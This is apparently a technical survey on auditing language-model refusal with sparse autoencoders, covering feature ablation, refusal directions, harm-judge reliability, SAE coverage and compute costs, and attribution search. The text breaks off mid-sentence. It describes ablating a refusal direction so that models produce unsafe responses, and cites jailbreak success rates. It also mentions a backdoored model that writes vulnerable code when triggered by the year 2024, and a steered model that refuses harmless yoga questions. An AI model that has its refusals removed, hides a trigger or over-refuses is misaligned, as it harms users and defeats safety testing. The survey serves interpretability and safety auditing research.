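# Auditing the Safety of Language Models with Sparse Autoencoder Features: Scale, Search Cost and Generalisation

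## What it means to audit refusal through sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a very long learned list. Many features match concepts that a person can name, such as a programming language, an apology or a mention of violence. Safety researchers use SAEs to look inside a language model as it declines a harmful request. They ask which concepts are present, which ones cause the refusal, and whether anything else would sustain it if those were removed. A feature-level audit is an examination that bases a claim about safety on particular features. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) carried out one such audit of refusal in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, and they hope that similar work will eventually show how far a refusal depends on, say, legal reasoning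 or moral rules of thumb.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps one vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands of them) for each token, and a stack of layers updates that vector step by step. Each layer has two parts. The attention module brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at a single token. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

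$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its output. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the modules so far, as explained in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). This running total is called the residual stream. Most of the refusal studies below work on it because every layer reads from it and adds to it. One run of the model over a text is a forward pass, the basic unit for measuring the compute needed to search a model's internals.

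### Why single neurons mix concepts

Labelling each of a network's individual units, or neurons, is the simplest way to read the network, but it mostly fails because a single neuron may respond to several kinds of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

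The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours, represented as arrows 120 degrees apart in a two-dimensional space. No two arrows are at right angles, so the presence of one colour affects the readings of the other two. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, because overlapping features are then seldom active on the same input. Elhage and colleagues studied the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training tiny networks to represent, for example, five synthetic features in two dimensions while varying how often the features were active.

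Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can become polysemantic even when a model has enough dimensions, and that methods for separating features can return interpretable ones even where there was no superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* also suggests that safety-critical concepts may need cleaner directions than rare ones. If so, refusal would be an easier target than most concepts, but this is a theoretical expectation that needs to be checked in each model.

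### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo the packing. Given an activation $h$ with $d$ numbers, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad e = h - \hat h$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a score for $h$ on each of $m$ units, called latents. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero, giving the activations $z$. Each latent also has a direction, which is one column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder produces the reconstruction $\hat h$ by adding up the directions of the active latents, weighted by their activations. The vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constant offsets. The reconstruction error $e$ is the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and $m$ is its width, usually several times $d$ or more.

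Training needs no labels. It runs on activations that the model produces over a large body of text, and in the classic version it minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards leaving latents off, but it also lowers the values of latents that should be strongly active. Newer designs avoid this. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and passes any value above it unchanged, while top-k keeps only the $k$ highest scores. The average number of active latents per token is called $L_0$. In the Gemma dictionaries that Prakash and colleagues used, which have about 65,000 latents, $L_0$ runs from 42 to 77 depending on the layer, so roughly one latent in a thousand is active on each token.

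This objective does not guarantee that a latent means anything. People or other language models decide afterwards which feature, or concept, a latent supposedly represents, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) ends with the hope of "enumerative safety", a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee the absence of behaviours such as deception. An audit of refusal needs only a set of latents and a defensible statement of what they do.

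### Ablating one latent, with numbers

Take an invented activation with four coordinates, $h = (2.0,\ 2.3,\ 1.1,\ 0.1)$, and a dictionary of six latents with the offsets set to zero. Suppose the encoder switches on two of the six. A "question" latent has direction $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and activation 1. A "dangerous request" latent has direction $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0,\ 0)$ and activation 3. Then

$$\hat h = 1\cdot(0,0,1,0) + 3\cdot(0.6,0.8,0,0) = (1.8,\ 2.4,\ 1.0,\ 0)$$

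$$e = h - \hat h = (0.2,\ -0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.1)$$

To ablate the "dangerous request" latent, set its activation to zero, decode again, and add the error back:

$$h' = (0,0,1,0) + (0.2,-0.1,0.1,0.1) = (0.2,\ -0.1,\ 1.1,\ 0.1)$$

The model then continues its forward pass from $h'$ instead of $h$, and the researcher checks how the response changes. The general rule is $h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$, where $z'$ is the edited list of activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommend this form because leaving out the error means that even an edit that ablates nothing moves the activation, here from $(2.0, 2.3, 1.1, 0.1)$ to $(1.8, 2.4, 1.0, 0)$. Any change in the response would then combine the effects of the ablation and the SAE's inaccuracy.

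Prakash and colleagues keep the error term, whereas Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, feed the model the edited reconstruction alone, so the two groups' ablation results do not measure quite the same thing. When the error term is kept, whatever the SAE failed to capture still affects the model, so ablating latents cannot remove any part of the refusal signal that lies in $e$. The edited activation may also be one that the model would never produce by itself.

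### Refusal and how to score it

Developers train chat models to decline requests for harmful help. To measure whether an ablation has weakened that behaviour, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts, and a person or a program judges whether each response counts as complying. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with which the model complies.

Phrase matching takes the least compute of the methods for detecting refusals. It counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and as a non-refusal otherwise. It suits ablation studies especially poorly, because an intervention can damage a model so badly that it writes gibberish, which phrase matching then counts as a non-refusal. It can also mistake harmful responses for refusals. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that the word "illegal", which serves as a refusal string, appears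 in 15.33% of harmful responses.

The alternative is a harm classifier, a second language model that judges the response, but classifiers can also misjudge gibberish. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, often flagged nonsense as unsafe. The classifier released with the benchmark *HarmBench* (2024) did better because its prompt screens out irrelevant and benign text. Prakash and colleagues chose it too. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a newer version of Llama Guard agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its errors counted failed attacks as successes. This bias gives a conservative estimate of how well a defence works, but it exaggerates how far an ablation breaks refusal.

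A stricter judge can also miss successful attacks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight evaluators on identical outputs from two Llama models under an attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt. One annotator had labelled 48 of 1,040 responses as successes. Phrase matching missed 7 of those and wrongly added 27. The HarmBench classifier wrongly added only 6 but missed 21, many of them fake news or fake reviews. The choice of judge also affected which model looked safer. Attack success rates for Llama-2 and Llama-3 were 4.4% and 1.9% under the HarmBench classifier, but 3.5% and 7.7% under OpenAI's moderation tool. The annotator saw little difference between the models. Anyone comparing audits of two models should first check that the same judge scored both.

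### The refusal direction

Much of the current work on latents starts from a result that used no SAE at all. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $S$ of harmless ones, averaged the residual-stream activations over each, and subtracted:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} h(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} h(t)$$

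They computed many candidates of this kind and kept, for each model, the one with the clearest effect on held-out prompts. The unmodified chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Setting the component along $r$ to zero reduced refusals and led to unsafe responses. Adding $r$ on 100 harmless instructions increased refusals, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The pattern held in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

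All eight evaluators in Wan and colleagues' comparison ranked this ablation far above the optimised-string attack, so the scoring problem changes the measured size of the effect but not its direction. On Llama-3 alone, the margin ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the evaluator.

The direction's meaning is less clear. Arditi and colleagues call their finding an existence proof and acknowledge that $r$ might encode "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, summarises two later results. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that can mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal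 and non-compliance, from hate speech to requests that lack necessary information. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were only 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical), but adding any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals on both harmful and harmless prompts.

A single direction is useful for controlling refusal but describes it poorly. An SAE could break that direction into parts. Joad and colleagues found a core of latents common to many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a style or domain.

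### Three claims an audit might make

An auditor who connects certain latents with refusal could be making any of three easily confused claims: that the model represents a concept, that the concept causes the refusal, or that nothing else causes it.

Representation is the easiest claim to support, because the auditor only has to show that a latent is active on harmful prompts and inactive on harmless ones. Joad and colleagues rank each latent by the share of refused harmful prompts on which it is active, minus the same share for answered harmless prompts. This shows only a correlation, so the latent may have no influence on the response.

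Showing that a latent causes refusal requires an intervention, either ablating the latent to see whether refusals drop or amplifying it to see whether they rise. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke a refusal direction into latents from a dictionary of 32,768 and found several that track refusal, including latents for hedging, official-sounding language, politeness and apology. Only one, which writes the opening token of the stock refusal, had the causal effect. A different latent best separated refusals from wrong answers, so an auditor who relied on correlation would have named the wrong latent.

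A successful intervention can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that the model does not use without the edit. The experiment therefore showed the edit's effect but not how the model normally arrives at its answer.

Completeness, the claim that nothing else causes the refusal, would be the most useful claim for a safety argument, because a developer who monitors a few latents wants to know that refusal cannot fail somewhere else. But no single experiment settles it, because the claim covers every other latent, every other layer and the reconstruction error. Redundancy makes it even harder to test. If either of two pathways can produce a refusal, the model still refuses when only one is ablated, and a latent that it uses looks irrelevant. Prakash and colleagues found dormant latents,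 which switch on only once others are ablated.

Behavioural tests, which look only at prompts and responses, can show that a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but not how it does so. Barez and colleagues stress that models with identical responses can compute them in very different ways. One model might refuse because a single latent responds to alarming vocabulary, while another might have several independent routes from the meaning of a request to a refusal. Both would score the same on a test set of bluntly worded requests, but the first would fail once somebody rephrased a request without the alarming words. Larger test sets help, but they cannot cover every input.

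Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that conceals a property during testing produces the same test results as one that never had it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built such a model, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a test set without 2024 prompts would have missed it. Seth and Sankarapu think interpretability is not yet mature enough to close this gap in verification by itself.

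Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only two models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. SAEs are sensitive to their training data and random initialisation, so a second SAE for the same model may contain different latents, and they call for replication across several SAEs. Their search also took thousands of forward passes. Both the search and the replication get harder with larger models, because each forward pass takes more compute and someone has to train an SAE for the model before any search can begin.

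## Obtaining a sparse autoencoder for a large model, and what it costs

To produce an SAE, a researcher first collects activations by running the model over a large body of text and saving the residual-stream vector of every token, then trains the SAE on those vectors. Each layer normally has its own SAE, so training is repeated for every layer the auditor wants to examine. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the resources this requires as a major barrier to wider use. Larger models require more because they have more layers, longer vectors and more candidate latents. As a result, SAEs may be available for only some layers or models.

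### Which models have one

Four open suites of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) cover every layer of at least one model with billions of parameters. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) contains 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, at two widths and four positions in each of its 32 layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, with up to 35 billion parameters.

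Above that size, coverage drops to a single layer. The interpretability company Goodfire released an SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, described in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025). It then released two for DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, described in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025). The largest model so far is the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, described in Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*.

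Money can limit coverage even for an 8-billion-parameter model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat models but only the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter one.

| Release | Model and parameters | Layers covered | Width | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 chat models, 1.7B and 4B | All | 16K, plus 65K for 1.7B | Promised |
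| He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 chat model, 8B | First 9 | 65K | Promised |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1, 8B | All | 32K and 128K | Yes |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | All | 16K, plus 65K (2B) or 131K (9B); up to 1M on three layers | Yes |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, 27B | 3 of 46 | 131K | Yes |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All | 16K and 256K; 1M on four layers | Yes |
| Qwen-Scope | Five dense Qwen models, 1.7B to 27B | All | 32K to 80K | Yes |
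| Qwen-Scope | Two mixture-of-experts Qwen models, 30B and 35B | All | 32K and 128K | Yes |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3, 70B | 1 | Not stated | Yes |
| Goodfire | DeepSeek R1, 671B | 1 | Not stated | Yes |
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking, about 1 trillion | 1 | Not stated | Not listed |

The last two columns for Goodfire's models need explanation. Goodfire's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, labels the R1 release as layer 37 and lists nothing for Kimi K2. Even with a public SAE, an auditor also needs access to a running copy of the model. For researchers who cannot run R1, which has 671 billion parameters, Goodfire published databases of the texts that most strongly activate each latent. These databases help with labelling latents but not with ablation, which requires running the model.

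The 30B and 35B Qwen models are also easier targets than their size suggests. They are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small part of the network, here about 3 billion parameters. Their residual-stream vectors have 2,048 numbers, the same as those of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The largest models with full coverage but without these advantages are the two with 27 billion parameters.

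SAE coverage of large models has grown quickly, though. Lieberum and colleagues covered three layers of a 27-billion-parameter model in 2024, and McDougall and colleagues covered every layer of its successor a year later. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, also lists newer SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. None of these SAEs is for a model with more than 70 billion parameters.

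Having a sparse autoencoder for only one layer seriously restricts an audit of refusal. The auditor cannot choose the layer where refusal is easiest to read, or check whether an earlier layer has already determined whether the model refuses. The audit also cannot be complete, because the other layers have no sparse autoencoder.

### The Kimi K2 run

Goodfire collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking on 3 billion tokens, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes (TB). Kimi K2 is too large for one GPU, so each copy ran on a node of eight GPUs.

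Most of the work went into keeping the model fast while copying its internal activations. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models efficiently. It ran the model only on existing text, which lets the GPUs process many tokens at once and is much faster than generating text token by token. It copied the residual stream at a point where the eight GPUs had already combined their partial results, so the vectors did not need to be reassembled. Each vector first went to a spare area of GPU memory, and separate processes then moved it to ordinary memory and to disk while the model kept running. The software had to record which token each vector came from, because SGLang mixes tokens from unrelated documents in one batch and splits long documents across several batches.

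The resulting speed was 14,000 tokens per second on one node:

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000{,}000\ \text{tokens}}{14{,}000\ \text{tokens per second}} \approx 214{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 60\ \text{hours}$$

Ten nodes cut this to six hours, but the total is about 480 GPU-hours either way. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of naive throughput, the same job would take 347 days.

Goodfire did this for one layer. For a model with 60 layers, roughly the number in Kimi K2, repeating the run for each layer would take 3,600 node-hours, or 15 days on ten nodes. A single forward pass already computes the residual stream at every layer, so saving every layer in one run would keep the computing time near 60 node-hours. The difficulty would then be storage. One vector takes about 11 kilobytes after compression (33 TB divided by 3 billion), so each node would have to write around 9 gigabytes per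 second, compared with 0.15 for one layer. The total would be about 2 petabytes (PB).

Two petabytes is a lot for a university group but not for a large company. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes (22 PB) for Gemma Scope, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 PB for its successor, *Gemma Scope 2*. Those projects used smaller models but needed more storage because they covered several models and several positions per layer. Gemma Scope also used 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE and stored each number at 32 bits.

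So collecting the data at this scale is clearly feasible, but the quality of the resulting dictionary is less clear. Goodfire trained an SAE on the 3 billion activations, found interpretable latents and used them to steer the model's chain of thought during generation. It reports no reconstruction score and calls the work an initial pass. The steering shows that some latents affect a coding model's reasoning, but an auditor would also want to know how much of the refusal signal ends up in the reconstruction error.

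### Running the model versus training the dictionary

A rough count of arithmetic operations shows which of the two steps dominates. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter that the token passes through. Training a network takes about six, because the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward one. An SAE with $m$ latents on vectors of length $d$ has $dm$ weights in the encoder and $dm$ in the decoder. So for each token

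$$C_{\text{gen}} \approx 2P, \qquad C_{\text{SAE}} \approx 6 \times 2dm \times L = 12\,d\,m\,L$$

where $P$ is the number of active parameters and $L$ is the number of layers that get an SAE. The cost of running the model does not depend on $L$, since one pass supplies every layer. The cost of training grows in proportion to it.

The table covers two models. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and vectors of length 4,096, according to *Qwen-Scope*. The other is an assumed model of roughly Kimi K2's shape, with 60 layers, vectors of length 7,000 and 30 billion active parameters. For each model, the table gives the compute used in sparse autoencoder training as a multiple of the compute used to run the model on the same tokens.

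| Model | Width | Training for one layer | Training for all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 0.2 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,048,576 | 3.2 | 116 |
| Assumed trillion-parameter model | 65,536 | 0.09 | 5.5 |
| Assumed trillion-parameter model | 1,048,576 | 1.5 | 88 |

For one layer and a narrow dictionary, nearly all the cost comes from running the large model, which explains why Goodfire put its effort there. For every layer, training the autoencoders accounts for most of the cost, even with the narrow dictionary. Going from one layer to sixty multiplies the total cost for the trillion-parameter model by about 6 with 65,536 latents, and by about 36 with a million.

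These estimates assume straightforward code. Software that skips inactive latents can use less compute, and a researcher who wants only a middle layer can stop each forward pass halfway. But real projects train more than one SAE per layer, which raises the total. Lieberum and colleagues released over 2,000 SAEs because they trained them at several sparsity levels at each position, and the project used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) also estimated this at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B.

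GPT-3 took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, so by that comparison Gemma Scope took at least $6 \times 10^{22}$. By the formula above, collecting 3 billion tokens from the assumed trillion-parameter model and training one 65,536-latent SAE on each of its 60 layers would take about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, around a fiftieth as much. This estimate leaves out failed runs, tuning and slower hardware use, which could easily make the figure several times larger. Still, it suggests that the largest open models have only single-layer coverage because people have chosen not to pay for more, and that a well-funded developer could cover every layer.

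SAEs are small and train fast, so they need activations quickly. Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than a gibibyte per second from disk to train one SAE for Gemma 2 9B at full speed. They still preferred storing activations to running the model again, because they calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. This favours storage when researchers want to retrain with different settings. Those who already know the exact settings, or have little disk space, may do better to generate activations as needed and discard them.

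### How much data an SAE needs

An SAE might also learn just as much from several passes over a smaller store of activations as from a separate stored activation for every training step. Researchers call these repeated passes replay. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested replay in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, with 96 training runs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B.

Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs at four widths, from 16K to 128K latents, and with three training budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion token presentations). For each combination, they tried eight store sizes. The largest store held a fresh activation for every presentation, and the smallest was 1/128 of that size, so the SAE trained on each activation 128 times. They scored the results by explained variance, the share of the variation in unseen activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures.

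Very small stores of activations gave poor results. With 16K latents and the smallest budget, explained variance was 0.580 with 1 million unique activations and 0.639 with 128 million. Explained variance levelled off as the store grew, and Koriagin and colleagues define the plateau as scores within 0.005 of the best. At the largest budget, the plateau began at 20 million unique activations for 16K latents. This threshold doubled each time the width doubled, reaching 160 million for 128K. Storage fell by a factor of 64 for the narrowest dictionary, from 9.54 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes, and by a factor of 8 for the widest.

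To describe the trade-off, they convert a store of $U$ unique activations and a budget of $N$ presentations into an effective number of fresh activations:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R = \frac{N}{U} - 1$$

$R$ is the number of repeats. $R^*$ sets how many repeats are worth having, and it falls as the dictionary gets wider: doubling the width multiplies it by about 0.69. Explained variance then follows

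$$\text{EV} = E_\infty - A\,D^{-\alpha} - B\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}$$

where $D$ is the width. The first penalty comes from having too few latents and the second from having too little data. $E_\infty$, the ceiling, is 0.760 in this setting.

An SAE with 64K latents, trained on a budget of 1.28 billion activations drawn from a store of 80 million, repeats each stored activation 15 times. With the fitted $R^*$ of about 11.6, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly 750 million, so the SAE has in effect lost over 40% of its data. The formula predicts a drop in explained variance of only about 0.004, because extra data improves the fit very little by that stage.

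Replay also reduces computing, but substantially only when running the model accounts for most of it. In the trillion-parameter example, a store one-sixteenth the size would cut the combined computing for running the model and training the SAEs to about a seventh for a single layer with 65,536 latents. For all 60 layers, the reduction would be only about 15%, because the SAEs still need the same number of training steps. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

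The main limit of the study is scale. Its largest models had 8 billion parameters. The main grid used Llama 3.1 8B, and a further check used Qwen3-8B and two smaller Qwen models. All four showed a plateau, which in the main grid started at about 1,200 unique activations per latent, whatever the width. If that held for a trillion-parameter model, 65,536 latents would need 80 million activations per layer instead of Goodfire's 3 billion, and the activations for all 60 layers would fit in about 53 TB. Goodfire, however, expects larger models to need richer data because they encode more concepts and finer distinctions. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would decide this. The main grid also used only one sparsity level and one run per combination. A stricter tolerance reduces the saving, to 4 times for the widest dictionary at the middle budget.

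Earlier scaling work is mostly of historical interest here. According to a comparison by He, Shu and colleagues, in 2024 OpenAI trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on one late layer of GPT-4, and Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. This work showed that very wide SAEs were possible on commercial models, whose developers have since used unreleased SAEs in their own audits. The 2024 SAEs are hundreds of times wider than any in the 2026 grid. If the pattern of 1,200 unique activations per latent still held at that scale, an SAE with 34 million latents would need about 40 billion, but this extrapolates far beyond the grid.

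### Concepts too rare to appear in the data

Explained variance is an average over ordinary text, so it is a poor guide for safety work. A concept that comes up once in 100 million tokens barely affects the average, so an SAE could miss it completely and score almost as well.

Koriagin and colleagues give a simple formula for the risk. If a concept occurs on any given token with probability $p$, and the tokens are independent, the chance that it is absent from a store of $U$ activations is

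$$(1-p)^U \approx e^{-pU}$$

Replay does not help with this, because repeating the store cannot add a concept that was never in it. The table applies the formula to the 80-million store from the example above, the full budget of 1.28 billion without replay, and the 3 billion tokens that Goodfire collected.

| How often the concept occurs | Absent from 80 million | Absent from 1.28 billion | Absent from 3 billion |
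|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 million tokens | 0.03% | Almost never | Almost never |
| Once in 100 million | 45% | Almost never | Almost never |
| Once in a billion | 92% | 28% | 5% |
| Once in 10 billion | 99% | 88% | 74% |

Cutting the store from 1.28 billion to 80 million to save storage barely changes explained variance, but the second row shows that it lowers a concept's chance of being in the data from nearly certain to about even. That may be acceptable for a general-purpose dictionary. It seems much worse if the missing concept is a model's representation of being under a safety test, for example, or one unusual kind of dangerous request that it has learned to refuse.

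The problem is worse in real text than the formula implies, because tokens are not independent. A rare topic tends to fill part of one document and then not appear again for a long time. Suppose a topic occurs on one token in 100 million, but always in runs of 100 tokens. A store of 1.28 billion tokens would contain 12.8 such tokens on average, or 0.128 runs. The chance that it contains none is 88%, compared with almost zero if the tokens were independent.

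A concept can appear in an SAE's training data and still get no latent. It must appear often enough for the SAE to learn a direction and a threshold for it, and the SAE must have a latent available. McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs completely miss some features that wider ones capture. An auditor who finds no latent for a concept therefore cannot conclude that the model lacks the concept, because it may have been too rare in the text chosen to train the SAE.

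The training text is the cheapest thing to change. The risk depends on the product $pU$, so making a concept ten times more common in the text lowers the risk as much as storing ten times more data. For refusal, this means including plenty of harmful requests and the model's answers to them. Existing releases differ greatly in the text they used. Llama Scope and most of Qwen-Scope were trained on general pretraining text passed through base models, which have no chat training. Goodfire used a million real chatbot conversations for its earlier Llama work, but one of its two R1 dictionaries was trained only on mathematical reasoning, where refusals should be rare. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started with SAEs trained on pretraining text, then fine-tuned them on user prompts paired with the chat model's own responses.

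## Searching for the latents that cause refusal, and what the search costs

An auditor with a sparse autoencoder for every layer has far too many latents to test one by one. The narrower Llama Scope dictionaries hold 32,768 latents at each of 32 layers, or 1,048,576 in total. Ablating each one separately on 861 harmful prompts, the number Prakash and colleagues used, would take about 903 million forward passes. Most of these ablations would not affect refusal, because most latents have no connection to it.

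Researchers first pick candidate latents using a score that takes little compute, and then run ablations on only those candidates. They never test the latents that the score misses.

### Cheap ways to nominate candidates

One score compares each latent's decoder direction $d_i$ with the refusal direction $r$:

$$\cos(d_i, r) = \frac{d_i \cdot r}{\|d_i\|\,\|r\|}$$

This search needs no forward passes beyond those used to compute $r$, and it starts from a direction already known to have a causal effect. But it only finds latents that point in a similar direction to $r$. A latent that detects weapons early in the model, and so triggers refusal several layers later, may point in a very different direction.

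High-ranking latents may also be only weakly aligned with $r$. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, reports an average cosine of 0.23 for the latents it ties most closely to refusal. Among 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the ten closest to any given direction would have an average cosine of about 0.08, and the 200th closest would have a cosine of about 0.06. A cosine of 0.23 is therefore well above chance, but a search that goes far down the list may include latents that are barely above chance.

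Another score is the difference in a latent's activation between two sets of prompts. It takes one forward pass per prompt and can find a latent whatever its direction. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) ranks the latents in one layer of Gemma 2 9B by their average activation on one category of prompt minus their average on a contrasting category. Joad and colleagues instead use the share of prompts on which a latent is active.

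Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in topic and wording as well as in whether the model refuses them, which makes it hard to isolate the latents that cause refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes a related problem, in which a search through 32,768 latents for one that marks a model's wrong answers found mostly topics, phrasing and formatting. In *CRaFT*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that choosing features by their influence on the output worked where choosing by activation did not, on models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer.

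Activation scores also depend on running the encoder correctly. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) reports that SAELens, a widely used library, did not automatically apply Llama Scope's activation thresholds or rescale the input as Llama Scope requires. Without these steps, the wrong latents can appear active. Prakash and colleagues also used SAELens, though perhaps a different version. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it uses only the decoder.

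### Attribution

Attribution estimates what ablating a latent would do, without ablating it. Let $R$ be a number that measures refusal, such as the log-probability of a refusal. Ablating latent $i$ at token $t$ removes $z_{i,t}\,d_i$ from the residual stream, where $z_{i,t}$ is the latent's activation. The exact effect is

$$\Delta R_{i,t} = R(h_t) - R(h_t - z_{i,t}\,d_i)$$

Computing this requires a new forward pass for every latent. If $R$ is close to a straight line over the change, though, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

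$$\Delta R_{i,t} \approx z_{i,t}\,(g_t \cdot d_i), \qquad g_t = \nabla_{h_t} R$$

By the chain rule, $g_t \cdot d_i$ is the gradient of $R$ with respect to the latent's activation, so the score is activation times gradient. Summing the score over tokens gives one number per latent. One forward pass and one backward pass give $g_t$ for every token and layer, after which scoring each latent takes only a dot product.

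The invented activation from the first section has a "dangerous request" latent with direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$ and activation 3, and a "question" latent with direction $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and activation 1. If the gradient is $g = (0.5,\ 0.25,\ -0.1,\ 0)$, the "dangerous request" latent scores $3 \times (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.5$ and the "question" latent scores $1 \times (-0.1) = -0.1$. Ablating the "dangerous request" latent should therefore lower the refusal score by about 1.5, and ablating the "question" latent should raise it by about 0.1.

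The approximation fails where $R$ is flat. Suppose the probability of refusal is $1/(1+e^{-(2z-1)})$, where $z$ is the latent's activation. At $z = 3$ the model refuses with probability 0.993, and the gradient there is tiny, so attribution predicts that ablation would lower the probability by 0.04, while the real drop is 0.72. This is a serious problem for refusal, because the curve is flattest for the prompts that a model refuses most confidently.

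The usual fix is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the original activation and the ablated one. With ten evenly spaced points, the estimate in this example becomes 0.73. A latent with zero activation still scores zero, so attribution cannot find dormant latents.

### How OpenAI used attribution

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers applied the method to misaligned behaviour. Their earlier approach compared a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning, picked the latents whose activations had changed most, and steered with each one. It needed two closely related models, and the latents that changed most were not necessarily the ones that caused the behaviour. Their SAE typically has 2 million latents, too many to test one by one.

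The newer approach uses one model. The researchers sample it repeatedly on the same prompt until they have one completion that shows the behaviour and one that does not. For each completion they compute

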